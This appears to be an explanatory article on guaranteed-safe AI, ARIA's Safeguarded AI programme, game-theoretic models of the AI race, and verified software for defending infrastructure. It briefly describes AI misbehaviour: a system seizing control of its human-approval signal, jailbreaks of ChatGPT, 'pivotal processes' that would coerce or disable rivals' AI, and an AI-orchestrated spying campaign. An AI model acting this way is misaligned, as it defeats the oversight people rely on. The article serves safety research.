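# Does stabilizing the world with guaranteed-safe AI require international restraints on general AI agents?

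## What is guaranteed-safe AI, and what danger is it meant to end?

Guaranteed-safe AI is artificial intelligence that its operators deploy only with a checkable proof that, in a stated mathematical model of the world, the chance of specified harms stays below a stated bound. The idea comes from engineering, where makers of aircraft and nuclear plants have to show in advance how rarely their systems will fail. In the early 2020s, a group of computer scientists proposed that developers of powerful AI should meet the same standard. Some of them also think that such AI systems, each confined to a set task, could end the period in which one careless or hostile developer might cause a global catastrophe. Others doubt that any technology can do this unless states restrict what people may build, and they argue for legal limits on computing power, licences for developers, or a ban on the most dangerous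 systems.

### The acute risk period

*Acute Risk Period*, a short wiki entry on the AI-risk forum LessWrong, defines the term as the period of history when all of civilization could be destroyed by nuclear war or AI. In debates about AI, the term usually refers more narrowly to the time when some actor could cause a global catastrophe by building or releasing dangerous AI.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley (MIRI, 2017) put ending the acute risk period first because it reasoned backwards from a good long-run future. It argued that humanity needs a stable period without time pressure to work out what such a future looks like, and that this period cannot begin while a catastrophe might come in any year. Ending the acute risk period would take some risk-mitigating technology. MIRI thought this technology would most likely come from "task-directed" AI, which would automate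 a small set of concrete science and engineering tasks and have only the capabilities those tasks require.

The period of danger ends only when nobody can cause the catastrophe any more. One laboratory building a safe system does not end it, because a less careful rival a few months behind could still do so. Competition also leaves less time for safety work. The successful project MIRI describes has a large enough lead to spend a substantial amount of time on safety measures, and nobody has such a lead in a close race. Governments face similar pressure, because a state that holds back its own laboratories may fear losing the military strength and economic growth that new technology brings.

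The laboratories now say much of this themselves. In September 2026, Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* that OpenAI, one of the leading competitors, wanted the race slowed. On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman asked AI laboratories to agree on limits to how smart superintelligence gets, with safeguards before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The same day, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for a "speed limit". He also put off pretraining Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*).

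### General agents and bounded systems

General AI agents, which pursue goals over many steps and across many domains with little human direction, cause the most concern. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) summarizes the reasons. To have an agent solve an open-ended problem, people must formally specify what counts as a solution, and these specifications tend to miss part of what they meant. Even if the goal is correct, the system may not learn it. For example, a system that learns from human approval may end up controlling the approval signal instead of doing what people want. And if a system's interests conflict with ours, greater intelligence would give it an advantage over us, like that of a chess grandmaster over a novice.

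A bounded system works on a set task within set limits, such as a controller that balances supply and demand on an electricity grid. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, Kolly and Segerie's 2023 account of the plan discussed below, lists several kinds of limit. Developers can limit how long the system runs by giving it a reward that turns negative if it has not shut down by a deadline. They can confine it to one subsystem of its environment. They can also limit its influence by requiring several separate policies to agree before the system acts, much as aircraft electronics use triple redundancy.

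A bounded system can still be powerful. In the plan that Kolly and Segerie describe, a top-level system runs for perhaps a week at a time, writes the instructions for narrow systems that each run for about a minute, and can function almost like a general intelligence. Only the deadline and the proof separate it from a general agent, so the plan depends heavily on the proof.

### How the proof works

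Developers today judge safety mostly by testing. They give a model a finite set of questions and estimate how often its answers are unsafe, or they ask skilled people to provoke the worst answers they can. These tests can expose faults but cannot show that none remain. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of release. In *Safeguarded AI*, the founding thesis of a British research programme, Dalrymple (2024) asks for a stronger guarantee, a bound on the chance of unsafe behaviour that holds across an infinite family of plausible starting conditions.

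The work begins with a world model, a mathematical description of the environment the system will act in. For the grid controller, it would cover demand, weather, line capacity and the ways equipment fails, and it must predict the effects of the controller's possible actions. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would give. The lowest level has no model, only assumptions implicit in the training data. Causal models that human experts have fully audited rank higher, and models formally proven to be sound simplifications of physical law rank higher still. AI can draft much of the world model, but people have to check it because every later step depends on it. Some things, especially human behaviour, are hard to predict. For these, the model can include a set of possible behaviours without assigning them probabilities, and the proof must then hold for all of them.

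Next comes the safety specification, the mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. Dalrymple prints an example, which in slightly simplified notation reads:

$$P_{\omega}\Big(\exists v:\ \mathrm{Harmed}(v,\ \text{AI acts},\ \omega)\ \wedge\ \neg\,\mathrm{Harmed}(v,\ \text{AI does nothing},\ \omega)\Big) < 10^{-4}$$

Here ω is one way everything unknown might turn out, and v is a person. For each ω, the formula compares two runs of the world model, one with the AI in control and one with a controller that does nothing. The probability that at least one person is harmed in the first run but not in the second must be below 1 in 10,000. If a storm injures the same person in both runs, that injury does not count against the AI.

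The third component is a verifier. One AI system learns the task, and another searches for a proof that the first meets the specification. The proof comes as a certificate detailed enough for a very simple program to check. People can verify that program themselves, so nobody has to trust the AI that found the proof, even if finding it took superhuman ability. If the search instead finds a case in which the specification fails, developers can use that case in further training.

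The gatekeeper, the safeguard built from these parts, lets the AI system act only if its proof of safety passes a check. In one version, the check runs before every action. If the check fails or takes too long, a backup takes over that has already been proved able to return the system to a safe state.

### What the proof leaves out

The example specification is quite narrow. It limits the chance that anyone is harmed but counts one broken arm the same as a million deaths. It also applies to one system at a time, so ten thousand independent deployments, each exactly at the limit, would together have about a 63 percent chance of harming someone. A regulator could write a stricter rule, but somebody has to think of each harm and define it. Dalrymple warns that a recipe for building AI that provably meets arbitrary specifications would make misuse easier, because it would work just as well for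 a bad actor's specification. For this reason, the thesis proposes keeping the machine-learning part of the research in a secure facility.

The gap between the model and the world is larger. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that provably meets its specification in the model over n steps will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With a one-in-a-million chance of error per step and ten thousand steps, this lower bound is about 99 percent. The allowance for a faulty model is then 1 in 100, a hundred times larger than the 1 in 10,000 in the example specification. With these numbers, tightening the specification would achieve little until the model improved.

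One objection is that nobody may be able to build a good enough model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the proof can take uncertainty about the model into account, and that every other approach to safety also rests on assumptions about the world, only less openly. They add that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably must be acting in a world predictable enough to model. This last point is a reason to think that an adequate model could exist, perhaps inside the dangerous AI, but not that people could read and audit it. They also concede that a more accurate model of humans may be less interpretable. One reviewer, commenting beneath Kolly and Segerie's account, considered building and running a robot factory a minimal requirement for useful AI, and found it implausible that anyone could do even that with a proof of this kind.

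Even a perfect proof covers only the system it is about and has no effect on an unverified agent in someone else's data centre. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that solving the technical problems is not enough unless the solutions are implemented globally.

### From the Open Agency Architecture to Safeguarded AI

David Dalrymple, who writes online as davidad, sketched the plan in 2022. *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* describes something closer to an organization than to a single agent: many people and AI services build the world model, state what they want from it, and bargain over which policy to deploy. The plan depends on several hypotheses. The first is that developers can train a world model that is accurate enough to end the acute risk period and that people can still understand as they do existing science. The second is that existential safety would be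 highly probable if the AI kept every feature on a certain list near zero, where the features are part of that model and intelligible to humans. This requires much less than a full theory of human values. Kolly and Segerie pass on Dalrymple's comparison: you can be confident your hearing is safe if the sound stays below 80 decibels, even without a deep understanding of music. Another hypothesis is that training can impose time limits that keep capable systems from irreversibly determining the future.

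The remaining hypothesis is that formal checking of trained systems will become feasible, and soon enough that switching to this method would be a strong improvement for an "implementation-adequate coalition". By this Dalrymple means roughly a weighted majority of the decision-makers whose choices about AI matter strategically, judged by their own preferences if they were well informed. He expected that if any hypothesis was false, the failure would show before deployment, so the attempt would fail without causing a catastrophe. That is more reassuring about the system itself than about the coalition, because if the coalition never forms, others will carry on building unverified agents. Kolly and Segerie pointed out that the major laboratories would have to agree to stop developing ever larger models for at least a year, and that without a consensus the plan could fail rapidly.

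The sketch became a government programme in February 2024, when the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, published the first version of Dalrymple's thesis. ARIA put £59 million behind Safeguarded AI. The programme was meant to show that a system behind a gatekeeper could outperform existing operations in at least one narrow field, such as grid balancing or clinical trials, where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, whose seventeen authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, followed the same year. It widened the single design into a family that covers any system whose world model, specification and verifier together yield a quantitative guarantee, however its developers produced the AI inside. In a later review beneath the 2023 account, one of its two authors praised Dalrymple's success in building support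 but complained that nobody had yet built even a toy prototype. The reviewer had also come to see international coordination as a bigger bottleneck than before.

### Defence and consent

Dalrymple's thesis contains two ways in which verified AI might end the danger. In the first, verified systems would defend against unverified AI by making infrastructure and institutions so resilient that a rogue agent could do only tolerable damage. This might work without the agreement of foreign laboratories or whoever releases the rogue agent, since the operator of a power grid, for example, can install a better controller without asking them. But the defences would have to be ready in time and cover whatever an attacker picks.

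Defence can also become coercion. Kolly and Segerie mention "pivotal processes" that the AI might carry out, such as nanobots everywhere or a very persuasive chatbot. A system that disabled other people's AI projects, or talked them into stopping, would need no consent either, but it would still impose a restraint chosen by whoever controlled the system.

The second way is to make it attractive for everyone to use only verified AI, so that there are no unverified agents to defend against. Proof certificates would help, because rivals who distrust each other could check them, possibly with cryptographic methods that keep the system secret. But a certificate covers only the system its owner presents, not any others the owner may run.

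This second route is itself a restraint, even if every party joins willingly. Dalrymple does not assume that verified AI will be better at everything, so people may not switch to it on their own. The thesis requires only that verified AI deliver more than 5 percent of the value of unconstrained AI along the way, and that the whole effort take less than 15 years. Anyone who keeps to the path may therefore forgo a great deal of money for a long time; Anthropic's delay, by comparison, was at least six weeks. Dalrymple hopes, based on a small game-theoretic model, that the parties' own incentives could hold the arrangement together. Whether incentives or a treaty hold it together, the arrangement requires that nobody run superhuman AI outside a system with a safety guarantee during those years.

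The thesis combines the two routes. Consent to restraint provides the years needed to build the defences, and once these are good enough, superhuman agents can be released safely and the restraint can lapse. By May 2026 the programme had a new director, Nora Ammann, and its plan had changed. In *Safeguarded AI*, the second version of the thesis, she judged timely international consensus on gatekeepers less likely and turned to societal resilience instead.

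## Would the availability of verified AI persuade rivals to stop racing?

Dalrymple thinks verified AI could persuade rivals to stop racing if scientists worldwide came to agree that his path is feasible and meets the thesis's two conditions: it would require less than 15 years of restraint and deliver more than 5 percent of unconstrained AI's value during that time. He calls this the programme's most aspirational theory of change. He argues that frontier developers would then have a new, cooperative Nash equilibrium, in which no developer could gain by changing only its own choices. They would stay on the safe path without being forced, as long as each expected the others to do the same.

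### The game

This claim rests on a two-page model in Appendix B of the thesis. Two players, who could be states or firms, each choose once between safe design and mainstream development, without seeing the other's choice. Choosing safe design means using superhuman AI only in verified form until the acute risk period is over, while choosing mainstream development means racing. One player wins, and the winner's design determines the outcome for both. Payoffs run from 0 for an accident, which is equally bad for everyone, to 1 for winning with mainstream AI that turns out to be aligned.

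Safe design costs its users money while the restraint lasts. If it lasts T years, and verified AI earns a share α₀ of unconstrained AI's returns in that time, the players keep this share of the total value:

$$\alpha = \alpha_0\,(1-\gamma^{T}) + \gamma^{T}$$

Here γ is the discount factor, the present worth of one pound received a year from now. Dalrymple sets it at 1/1.0533, using the American federal funds rate of 5.33 percent at the time of writing. The term γᵀ is the share of all discounted future value that arrives after the restraint ends, which the players receive in full. In the published case, the restraint lasts 10 years, and verified AI earns 16.9 percent of the full value during that time. About 59.5 percent of the discounted value arrives after year ten, so α = 0.169 × 0.405 + 0.595, or about 0.66.

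The remaining numbers are assumptions. Mainstream AI causes an accident with probability 50 percent, safe design with probability 0.6 percent. Players who make the same choice each win half the time, but a safe player beats a racer only 5 percent of the time. The loser to an aligned mainstream AI keeps 10 percent of the winner's value. Losing to a safe design costs only about 1 percent, because Dalrymple defines safe design as multilateral. Together these give the following payoffs to a player:

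| | Rival chooses safe design | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses safe design | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Player races | 0.51 | 0.28 |

For example, a lone racer wins 95 percent of the time and avoids an accident in half of those cases, which contributes 0.475 to its expected payoff. The small chance of losing to the safe rival adds 0.03, for a total of 0.51. If both race, half of all cases end in an accident, and in the other half a player gets 1 or 0.1 with equal probability, so each player's expected payoff is 0.275.

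### Two stable outcomes

If its rival chooses safe design, a player gets a payoff of 0.66 from safe design and 0.51 from racing. If its rival races, it gets 0.08 from safe design and 0.28 from racing. It is therefore an equilibrium for both to choose safe design, and also for both to race. This is a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to cooperate if the other does but is safer not cooperating if it doubts the other.

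How much doubt is too much follows from the table. If a player thinks the rival will choose safe design with probability p, safe design pays more when

$$0.66p + 0.08(1-p) > 0.51p + 0.28(1-p)$$

which requires p to be above about 0.57. (This threshold, like the others below, is a calculation from the model and not a figure of Dalrymple's.) A player with no idea what the rival will do, who puts the odds at fifty-fifty, should race, because racing then pays 0.39 on average and safe design 0.37. So the players can end up in the worse equilibrium even though both understand the game perfectly and both would prefer the better one.

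A penalty on racing of more than 0.20 would remove the problem, because safe design would then be best whatever the rival does. A penalty of 0.10 would cut the necessary confidence from 57 to 28 percent. Both penalties are very large, since 1 on this scale is the value of winning the race with aligned superhuman AI. However, *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which also models the race as a stag hunt, argues that no realistic commitment between states can change the relative payoffs when a state believes its survival is at stake.

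Improving verified AI cannot replace the penalty. Even if α is 1, so that verified AI is worth exactly as much as unconstrained AI from the first day, a player who is certain that the rival will race still does better by racing (0.28) than by stopping (0.10). This is because a safe player loses to a racer 19 times out of 20, and the quality of verified AI matters only if the safe side wins. Raising α to 1 does reduce the confidence a player needs that the rival will also stop, to 28 percent. In this model, verified AI can therefore make a mutual stop worthwhile, but no increase in its value makes it worthwhile to stop alone. For that, a safe developer would have to beat a racer about 37 percent of the time, with the other published numbers unchanged.

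### How much depends on the numbers

The assumed accident risk of mainstream AI matters most. If the players put it below about 34 percent, each does better by racing against a safe rival than by choosing safe AI too. The game then becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by racing whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither raced. Mutual restraint is better for both even at zero accident risk, because the loser of a race keeps so little. Two racers would then get 0.55 each on average, while two safe players would get 0.66 each.

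Dalrymple's figure of 50 percent does not come from evidence about accidents. He calls it "minimally confident", and a footnote supports it with a mathematical argument about which probability commits its holder to least. The players, however, will act on their own estimates, and a laboratory that trusts its safety team will probably arrive at a lower one. Even at 40 percent, the confidence a player needs in the rival rises steeply, as these calculations from the model show:

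| Change to the published case | Confidence in the rival needed |
|---|---|
| None | 57% |
| Accident risk of mainstream AI is 40% | 82% |
| Restraint lasts 13 years and verified AI earns 6% | 87% |
| Restraint lasts 5 years | 40% |
| Discount rate is 1% | 32% |
| Loser of a race keeps 50% | 41% |
| An accident counts as −1 instead of 0 | 22% |

The row with 13 years and 6 percent roughly matches Dalrymple's own numbers. His chart of the game marks three points. The first, at about 30 years and 3 percent, represents how people saw verified AI when he wrote. It lies in a region he labels deadlock, where mutual restraint is worth less to the players than mutual racing. The second, the published case, is where he thought the truth would lie after a successful programme. The third, at 13 years and 6 percent, is how he expected people to see verified AI by then. The third point is the one that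 matters, because people act on what they believe. The game there is still a stag hunt, but only barely, since a player needs to be 87 percent sure that the rival will show restraint before doing the same.

The two headline conditions, under 15 years and over 5 percent, are also slightly too loose for a project that barely meets both. If verified AI earns 5 percent, the game remains a stag hunt only if the restraint lasts no longer than about 14 years. A 15-year restraint would require verified AI to earn nearly 9 percent.

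If players discount the future less, the game is a prisoner's dilemma over a much smaller range of accident risks. Dalrymple's use of the federal funds rate is meant to reflect how large flows of capital value time, but he also tries 1 percent, since a government concerned with future generations might use a lower rate. At 1 percent, the accident risk below which the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma drops from 34 percent to about 9 percent. Between those two levels of risk, investors could face a prisoner's dilemma over the same technology when governments do not.

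Surprisingly, the strength of the proof matters less. The cooperative equilibrium would disappear only if the safe design's accident risk rose above 24 percent, forty times the published figure. That margin is reassuring for the incentive argument because an accurate world model is so hard to build, but an accident risk that high would be terrible for everyone other than the rivals.

Limiting the model to two players also makes the result look more favorable. Suppose that one racer can spoil the arrangement, and that a player faces six rivals, each of whom has an independent 90 percent chance of holding back. The chance that all six hold back is 53 percent, below the 57 percent the player needs.

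### Adding defence

The published model leaves out the main benefit hoped for in the thesis, which is that verified systems would protect against rogue AI. In the model, a safe player gets nothing if a racer wins and then has an accident. Let d be the share of the 0.66 that the safe player keeps after such an accident, with d = 0 in the published model. A racer beats a safe player and then has an accident 47.5 percent of the time, so protection adds 0.475 × 0.66 × d to the safe player's 0.08. The total passes 0.28 once d exceeds about 0.62. Above that value, safe design is the best choice whatever the rival does, and neither trust nor a treaty would be necessary.

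That conclusion depends on the defences protecting only the player who built them. If they protect a racing rival equally well, then once d reaches about 0.47, a player does better by racing against a safe rival and relying on that rival's defences. Between 0.47 and 0.62, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Above 0.62, it becomes a game of chicken, in which each player would rather race while the other maintains the defences, but would rather maintain them itself than have neither do so.

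Real defences would probably fall in between. A state can keep a hardened power grid to itself, but a repaired flaw in widely used software protects everyone who installs the new version, and containing a rogue agent that spreads across borders helps every country. Moderately good defences could thus weaken the case for restraint without being able to replace restraint, a possibility that neither the thesis nor its model covers. The player who is losing the race would also have to finish the defences before the accident.

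### What other models of the race find

In the best-known earlier model, which Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published in 2016, safety slows competitors down instead of costing them money. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes n competitors, each of which has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The competitor with the highest score, c − s, wins, and a disaster leaves everyone with zero. A team with a capability of 0.8 that takes every precaution scores −0.2 and loses to a team with a capability of 0.3 that takes none. Each competitor has a reason to cut safety, and doing so gives the others a reason to cut theirs. Dalrymple's game keeps this handicap, since a competitor that chooses safety has a 5 percent chance of beating one that races, but it adds a reward for cooperating.

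Researchers disagree about whether fear of a shared catastrophe can restrain anyone. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) considers races in which the catastrophe would hit everyone and the winner takes almost the entire prize. It finds that racing is then the only rational strategy, however large the catastrophe and even if it means extinction, because the same loss appears in every player's payoff and cancels out of the decision.

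In Dalrymple's game, if the rival races, a player who holds back lowers the chance of an accident only from 50 to 47.5 percent. If the rival holds back, a player who races raises it from 0.6 to 47.5 percent. Fear of an accident can therefore keep two players from starting to race, but it does very little to stop two who are already racing. The pessimistic result applies when both are already racing, as the leading laboratories are in 2026.

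*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose between pausing and racing to superintelligence, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. With a risk this low, Dalrymple's game would be a prisoner's dilemma, in which a lone racer gets 0.84. But the paper also treats a catastrophe as a greater loss than a safe victory is a gain. Dalrymple scores losing the race at 0.1 and an accident at 0, so his scale hardly separates the two. With a 15 percent accident risk, his game becomes a stag hunt again only if an accident is scored at about −1.35 or lower. Much of the disagreement over which game the rivals are playing is about whether the people in charge think extinction is much worse than coming second.

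Roussel and colleagues also drop the assumption that the players are equals. In their model, both players race when they are nearly level and fear catastrophe too little, and both pause when they fear it enough. Between these cases, the model produces a trust game like Dalrymple's, as well as an outcome that a symmetric model cannot produce, in which the front-runner pauses and the laggard sees a chance to overtake. A front-runner that adopted verified AI to set an example would risk being overtaken in this way.

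A single simultaneous choice is a crude picture of a race that lasts for years, in which each side watches the other. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms change speed at any moment. Safety research advances at a steady speed g, a fraction of the firms' top speed, and whenever the leading firm gets ahead of it, a disaster may end both firms' profits. Let a be the rate at which a firm's profits grow with its own capability, and b the rate at which they shrink as its rival's capability grows. What happens depends on how dangerous racing is, which they summarize in an effective hazard rate:

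- Below (1 − g)(a − b), racing is an equilibrium and the firms cannot sustain a safe pace.
- From there up to (1 − g)a, racing and keeping to a safe pace are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)a, keeping to a safe pace is an equilibrium and racing is not.

With a = 2, b = 1 and g = 0.5, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1. The middle range resembles Dalrymple's stag hunt, except that a firm can now answer a rival's sprint with its own, and this threat helps hold both back. Faster safety research makes a safe pace easier to sustain, which supports the idea behind ARIA's programme. But if risk rises in proportion to how far the leader is ahead of safety, the racing equilibrium can survive even when safety research moves almost as fast as the firms can. Hidden progress makes things worse, because a firm that can conceal its internal models has time to build a lead before its rival reacts. Being able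 to check on rivals therefore matters even in a model without a treaty.

Whether rivals stop also depends heavily on trust. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that would each stop if their rival did, but suspect that the rival may be the kind that never stops. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At middling levels, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both equilibria. When trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. Better information can do harm at first when trust is middling, because quicker news of a rival's stop tempts each firm to wait for that news before stopping itself.

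The heads of AI laboratories have described preferences much like those in a stag hunt. Fudenberg and Koh report that in January 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both favoured a pause if all their competitors would pause too, though Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be hard to achieve. By September, Amodei was calling for a slower pace, with support from Sam Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk. Such statements are easy to make, but these men came to favour restraint without anyone having shown them a working gatekeeper for frontier AI. This suggests that growing fear of an accident may influence rivals more than the earnings from a safe alternative.

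### What became of ARIA's plan

ARIA never tested the argument. Its original programme reserved £18 million for machine-learning work meant to turn frontier models into verified systems. ARIA planned to give the money to one organization and invited bids by 1 October 2025, but it cancelled the competition the following month. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that many of the abilities the grant was meant to develop would soon arrive without it, and that ARIA would probably have found no team worth funding.

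If ordinary progress produces the AI that writes the proofs, the restraint could be shorter. In the game, shortening it from 10 years to 5 lowers the necessary confidence from 57 to 40 percent. But the same progress makes unconstrained AI more tempting and leaves less time to reach an agreement.

ARIA's next change of plan, dropping the second phase of its planned demonstrations, weakened the argument more. ARIA had hoped this phase would show a much safer way of deploying AI than a general-purpose chat service. It explained that the speed of progress had falsified the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI (AI that serves harmful purposes as well as useful ones) "might not be made openly available". Dalrymple's game has two players, each of whom can still decide whether to unleash dangerous AI. Once such systems are on general sale, many more people can use them dangerously, and an agreement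 between two leading developers doesn't cover them. Developers could still agree to withhold the next, more powerful generation, so the argument could still apply, but it would have to hold with far more players and less time than the model assumed.

The £18 million went instead to tools for mathematical modelling and proof, and Ammann's thesis of May 2026 turns to resilience, starting with cybersecurity. She judged that a timely consensus had become less likely, but this does not settle whether governments and laboratories would have kept to an agreement once they had one, which is the question the game was built to answer. In the game's terms, the programme used to try to raise each player's confidence in the other, and now tries to raise d, the share of value that survives another player's accident.

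## Can verified software protect critical infrastructure from unrestrained AI?

ARIA's turn to resilience rests on the idea that defenders can build software that attackers cannot break into, however capable they become. In ordinary security practice, testers run a program on a sample of inputs, and the maker patches the flaws they missed as people find them. Nobody knows how many flaws are left after each patch. A software proof, by contrast, covers every possible input.

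### How a proof rules out a class of attack

Verification can catch errors that testing might miss. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (Ho, Fournet and colleagues, 2026) reports one such error, found while verifying code for FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. One function compares two lists of 16-bit numbers and should return 255 if they are identical and 0 if they are not, but it shifted an intermediate result by 8 bits instead of 16. It still gives the right answer for identical lists, and for lists whose differences, combined bit by bit, come to 256 or less, so tests that tried only small changes would miss the error. For larger differences, the function returns a number other than 0, and the program can then reveal a value that depends on the secret it should protect. The theorem to be proved covers every pair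 of lists of equal length, so it cannot be proved for the faulty code.

The same reasoning applies to whole families of flaws. In 2014, researchers discovered Heartbleed, a missing check in a widely used encryption library that let attackers read secret keys from a computer's memory. A proof of memory safety shows that no input can make a program read or write outside the memory set aside for it. This rules out Heartbleed and every similar attack on that program, including those nobody has thought of. A proof of functional correctness goes further and shows that the code does exactly what its specification describes.

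Such a theorem holds no matter who chooses the inputs, so greater intelligence does not help an attacker against the part of the system the theorem covers. ARIA bases its case for defence on this point in its May 2026 call for cybersecurity proposals. Attackers now have the advantage because they need only one chain of flaws, while defenders must secure every entry point. ARIA attributes this to how people build software today. If engineers can specify what a program is allowed to do and prove that it never does anything else, an attacker who can only send it data cannot find an input that makes it misbehave.

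### The HACMS tests

The best practical evidence comes from High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme run by DARPA, the American military's research agency. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes its tests on a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter with room for two pilots. The programme also worked on cars. It began by giving professional attackers, the Red Team, six weeks with the vehicles, their documentation and their source code. The Red Team found serious vulnerabilities in every vehicle. They connected to the quadcopter in flight, made it ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took control.

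The researchers then rebuilt the quadcopter's software with about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code. They proved that the code was memory-safe, that it would discard any malformed or unauthenticated message, and that the motor controller would eventually act on every valid message that reached the aircraft. They did not prove all of the code functionally correct. The Red Team spent another six weeks on the new version, again with the full source code, and could not break in.

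In a harder test, the researchers divided each aircraft's mission computer into two partitions, separated by seL4, a verified kernel (the core of an operating system, which controls access to memory and devices). One partition held the critical code, including everything that communicated with the ground. The other ran Linux and an unverified camera application, and the Red Team received full administrator rights to it. After six weeks, the team had not broken into either aircraft remotely, escaped from the Linux partition or disrupted either aircraft's operation. DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* (2025) adds that the attackers failed again with the helicopter in the air and two test pilots aboard. Hackers at the DEF CON security conference later tried to break into the drone and failed.

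These attackers were people with limited time, and a capable AI could search for much longer. It would still gain nothing by attacking the partition's boundary in ways the proof covers. It might do better by breaking the programme's assumptions that attackers have no physical access and that the hardware is correct. The partition also did not protect the software inside it. The Red Team completely destroyed the camera application in an attack during a quadcopter flight. A water company that left its pump controller in the unverified partition could lose its pumps while the rest of the system kept working.

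### What a proof used to cost

seL4 was small enough to verify but took many years of work. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, counts 8,700 lines of C, of which it verified 7,500, and about 200,000 lines of proof. Fisher and colleagues report 11 person-years for the proof itself and another nine for the tools and methods behind it. Other published totals run to 25 or 27 person-years because they include design and programming.

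Verifying 8,700 lines took 20 person-years, or one person-year for every 435 lines. At that rate, a control system of a million lines would take about 2,300 person-years. Excluding the nine person-years spent building tools lowers the estimate to about 1,260, which is still far too much for nearly any operator. Both figures could be too low, because effort has historically grown faster than system size.

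Fisher and colleagues drew two lessons from this. Engineers should verify only the code that the rest of the system depends on for its security, and they should write that code together with its proof, since proving things about existing code is harder. The first lesson makes the million-line figure less discouraging, because HACMS protected whole aircraft without verifying everything on board. The second is a problem for infrastructure, which runs largely on existing software.

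### How far AI has cut the cost

AI has greatly reduced the labour of finding proofs. ARIA's call cites a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 specifications, on which off-the-shelf language models wrote both a program and its proof for 82 percent of the tasks in one verification language, 44 percent in another and 27 percent in Lean, a widely used proof checker. By October 2026, *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) had reported Lean proofs for every theorem in a different benchmark, at a median of three minutes and about a dollar each. The benchmarks set different tasks, so comparing the figures does not directly measure progress. The 2026 team verifies code for customers, and it does not yet know how well its results carry over to specifications written from scratch.

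Work on real software is more informative. Ho and colleagues verified 16,700 lines of SymCrypt, the encryption library that Microsoft uses in Windows, and reported that AI-written proofs cost an average of a few dollars per line of code. At that rate, proofs for a million lines would cost a few million dollars. Early in the project, the team took about six months to complete one part of an encryption algorithm. By September 2026, an AI agent took about a week to specify, program and verify another entire algorithm, followed by a few days of human review. The team presents this as its experience, not a measured gain, because its tools improved over the same period.

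In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) describe how they used AI agents to verify xv6, a small but complete operating system kernel that MIT uses for teaching, in 102 days. Xv6 is a closer comparison to seL4.

| | seL4 (2009) | xv6 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Size of kernel | 8,700 lines of C | 6,657 lines of C and assembly |
| Size of proof | about 200,000 lines | about 1.6 million lines |
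| Effort | about 20 person-years | 102 days |

If both researchers worked full time, they verified about 12,000 lines per person-year, some 27 times the rate for seL4. At that rate, a million lines would take about 84 person-years. The comparison is rough because the proofs cover different things. The xv6 proof covers several processor cores working at once and individual steps within a machine instruction. But it does not show that one program cannot spy on another, as seL4's proof does.

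Neither xv6 nor much of the SymCrypt code was designed for verification, so the advice to avoid existing code is somewhat less persuasive now. When Kaashoek and Zeldovich changed and recompiled xv6, an agent repaired the proofs within hours. This matters for infrastructure because if proofs took too much work to update, operators would have to choose between applying security fixes and keeping their guarantees.

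People still have to decide what to prove. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found that agents given a vague goal could spend days adding lemmas without getting any closer to it, and the researchers' instructions were about three times as long as their paper. The cost per line is therefore likely to fall most for software such as encryption, where a published standard already states what the program should do.

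### AI on the attack and ARIA's response

AI also makes flaws easier to find. ARIA's call reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 discovered 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, and that Mozilla, its developer, rated 14 of them as high-severity. A later model, Claude Mythos Preview, found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, which is among the most carefully secured operating systems. The flaw let anyone who could connect to a machine running OpenBSD crash it. The same model found flaws in Linux that let an ordinary user take complete control of a computer.

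The same ability helps defenders, who can repair such flaws if they find them first. Which side benefits more depends on who acts sooner. A browser maker can send a repair to its users quickly, while a power company may have to wait until it can safely stop the equipment. An attacker could use that time to exploit flaws that others have already fixed. The call also cites Anthropic's November 2025 report on how it disrupted a spying campaign that AI had orchestrated.

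ARIA offered £20 million to test whether proofs can give defenders the advantage. It planned to fund three to six building teams, at roughly £2.5 million to £3.5 million each, and one independent attack team. The work would run in eight-week rounds from September 2026 to the end of November 2027. In each round, the builders would have six weeks to make and verify a component, and the attackers would then have one week to try to break it. The attackers could watch the work throughout, which would partly make up for having one week instead of the six that attackers had in HACMS. The last week would be for studying the results and choosing a harder target.

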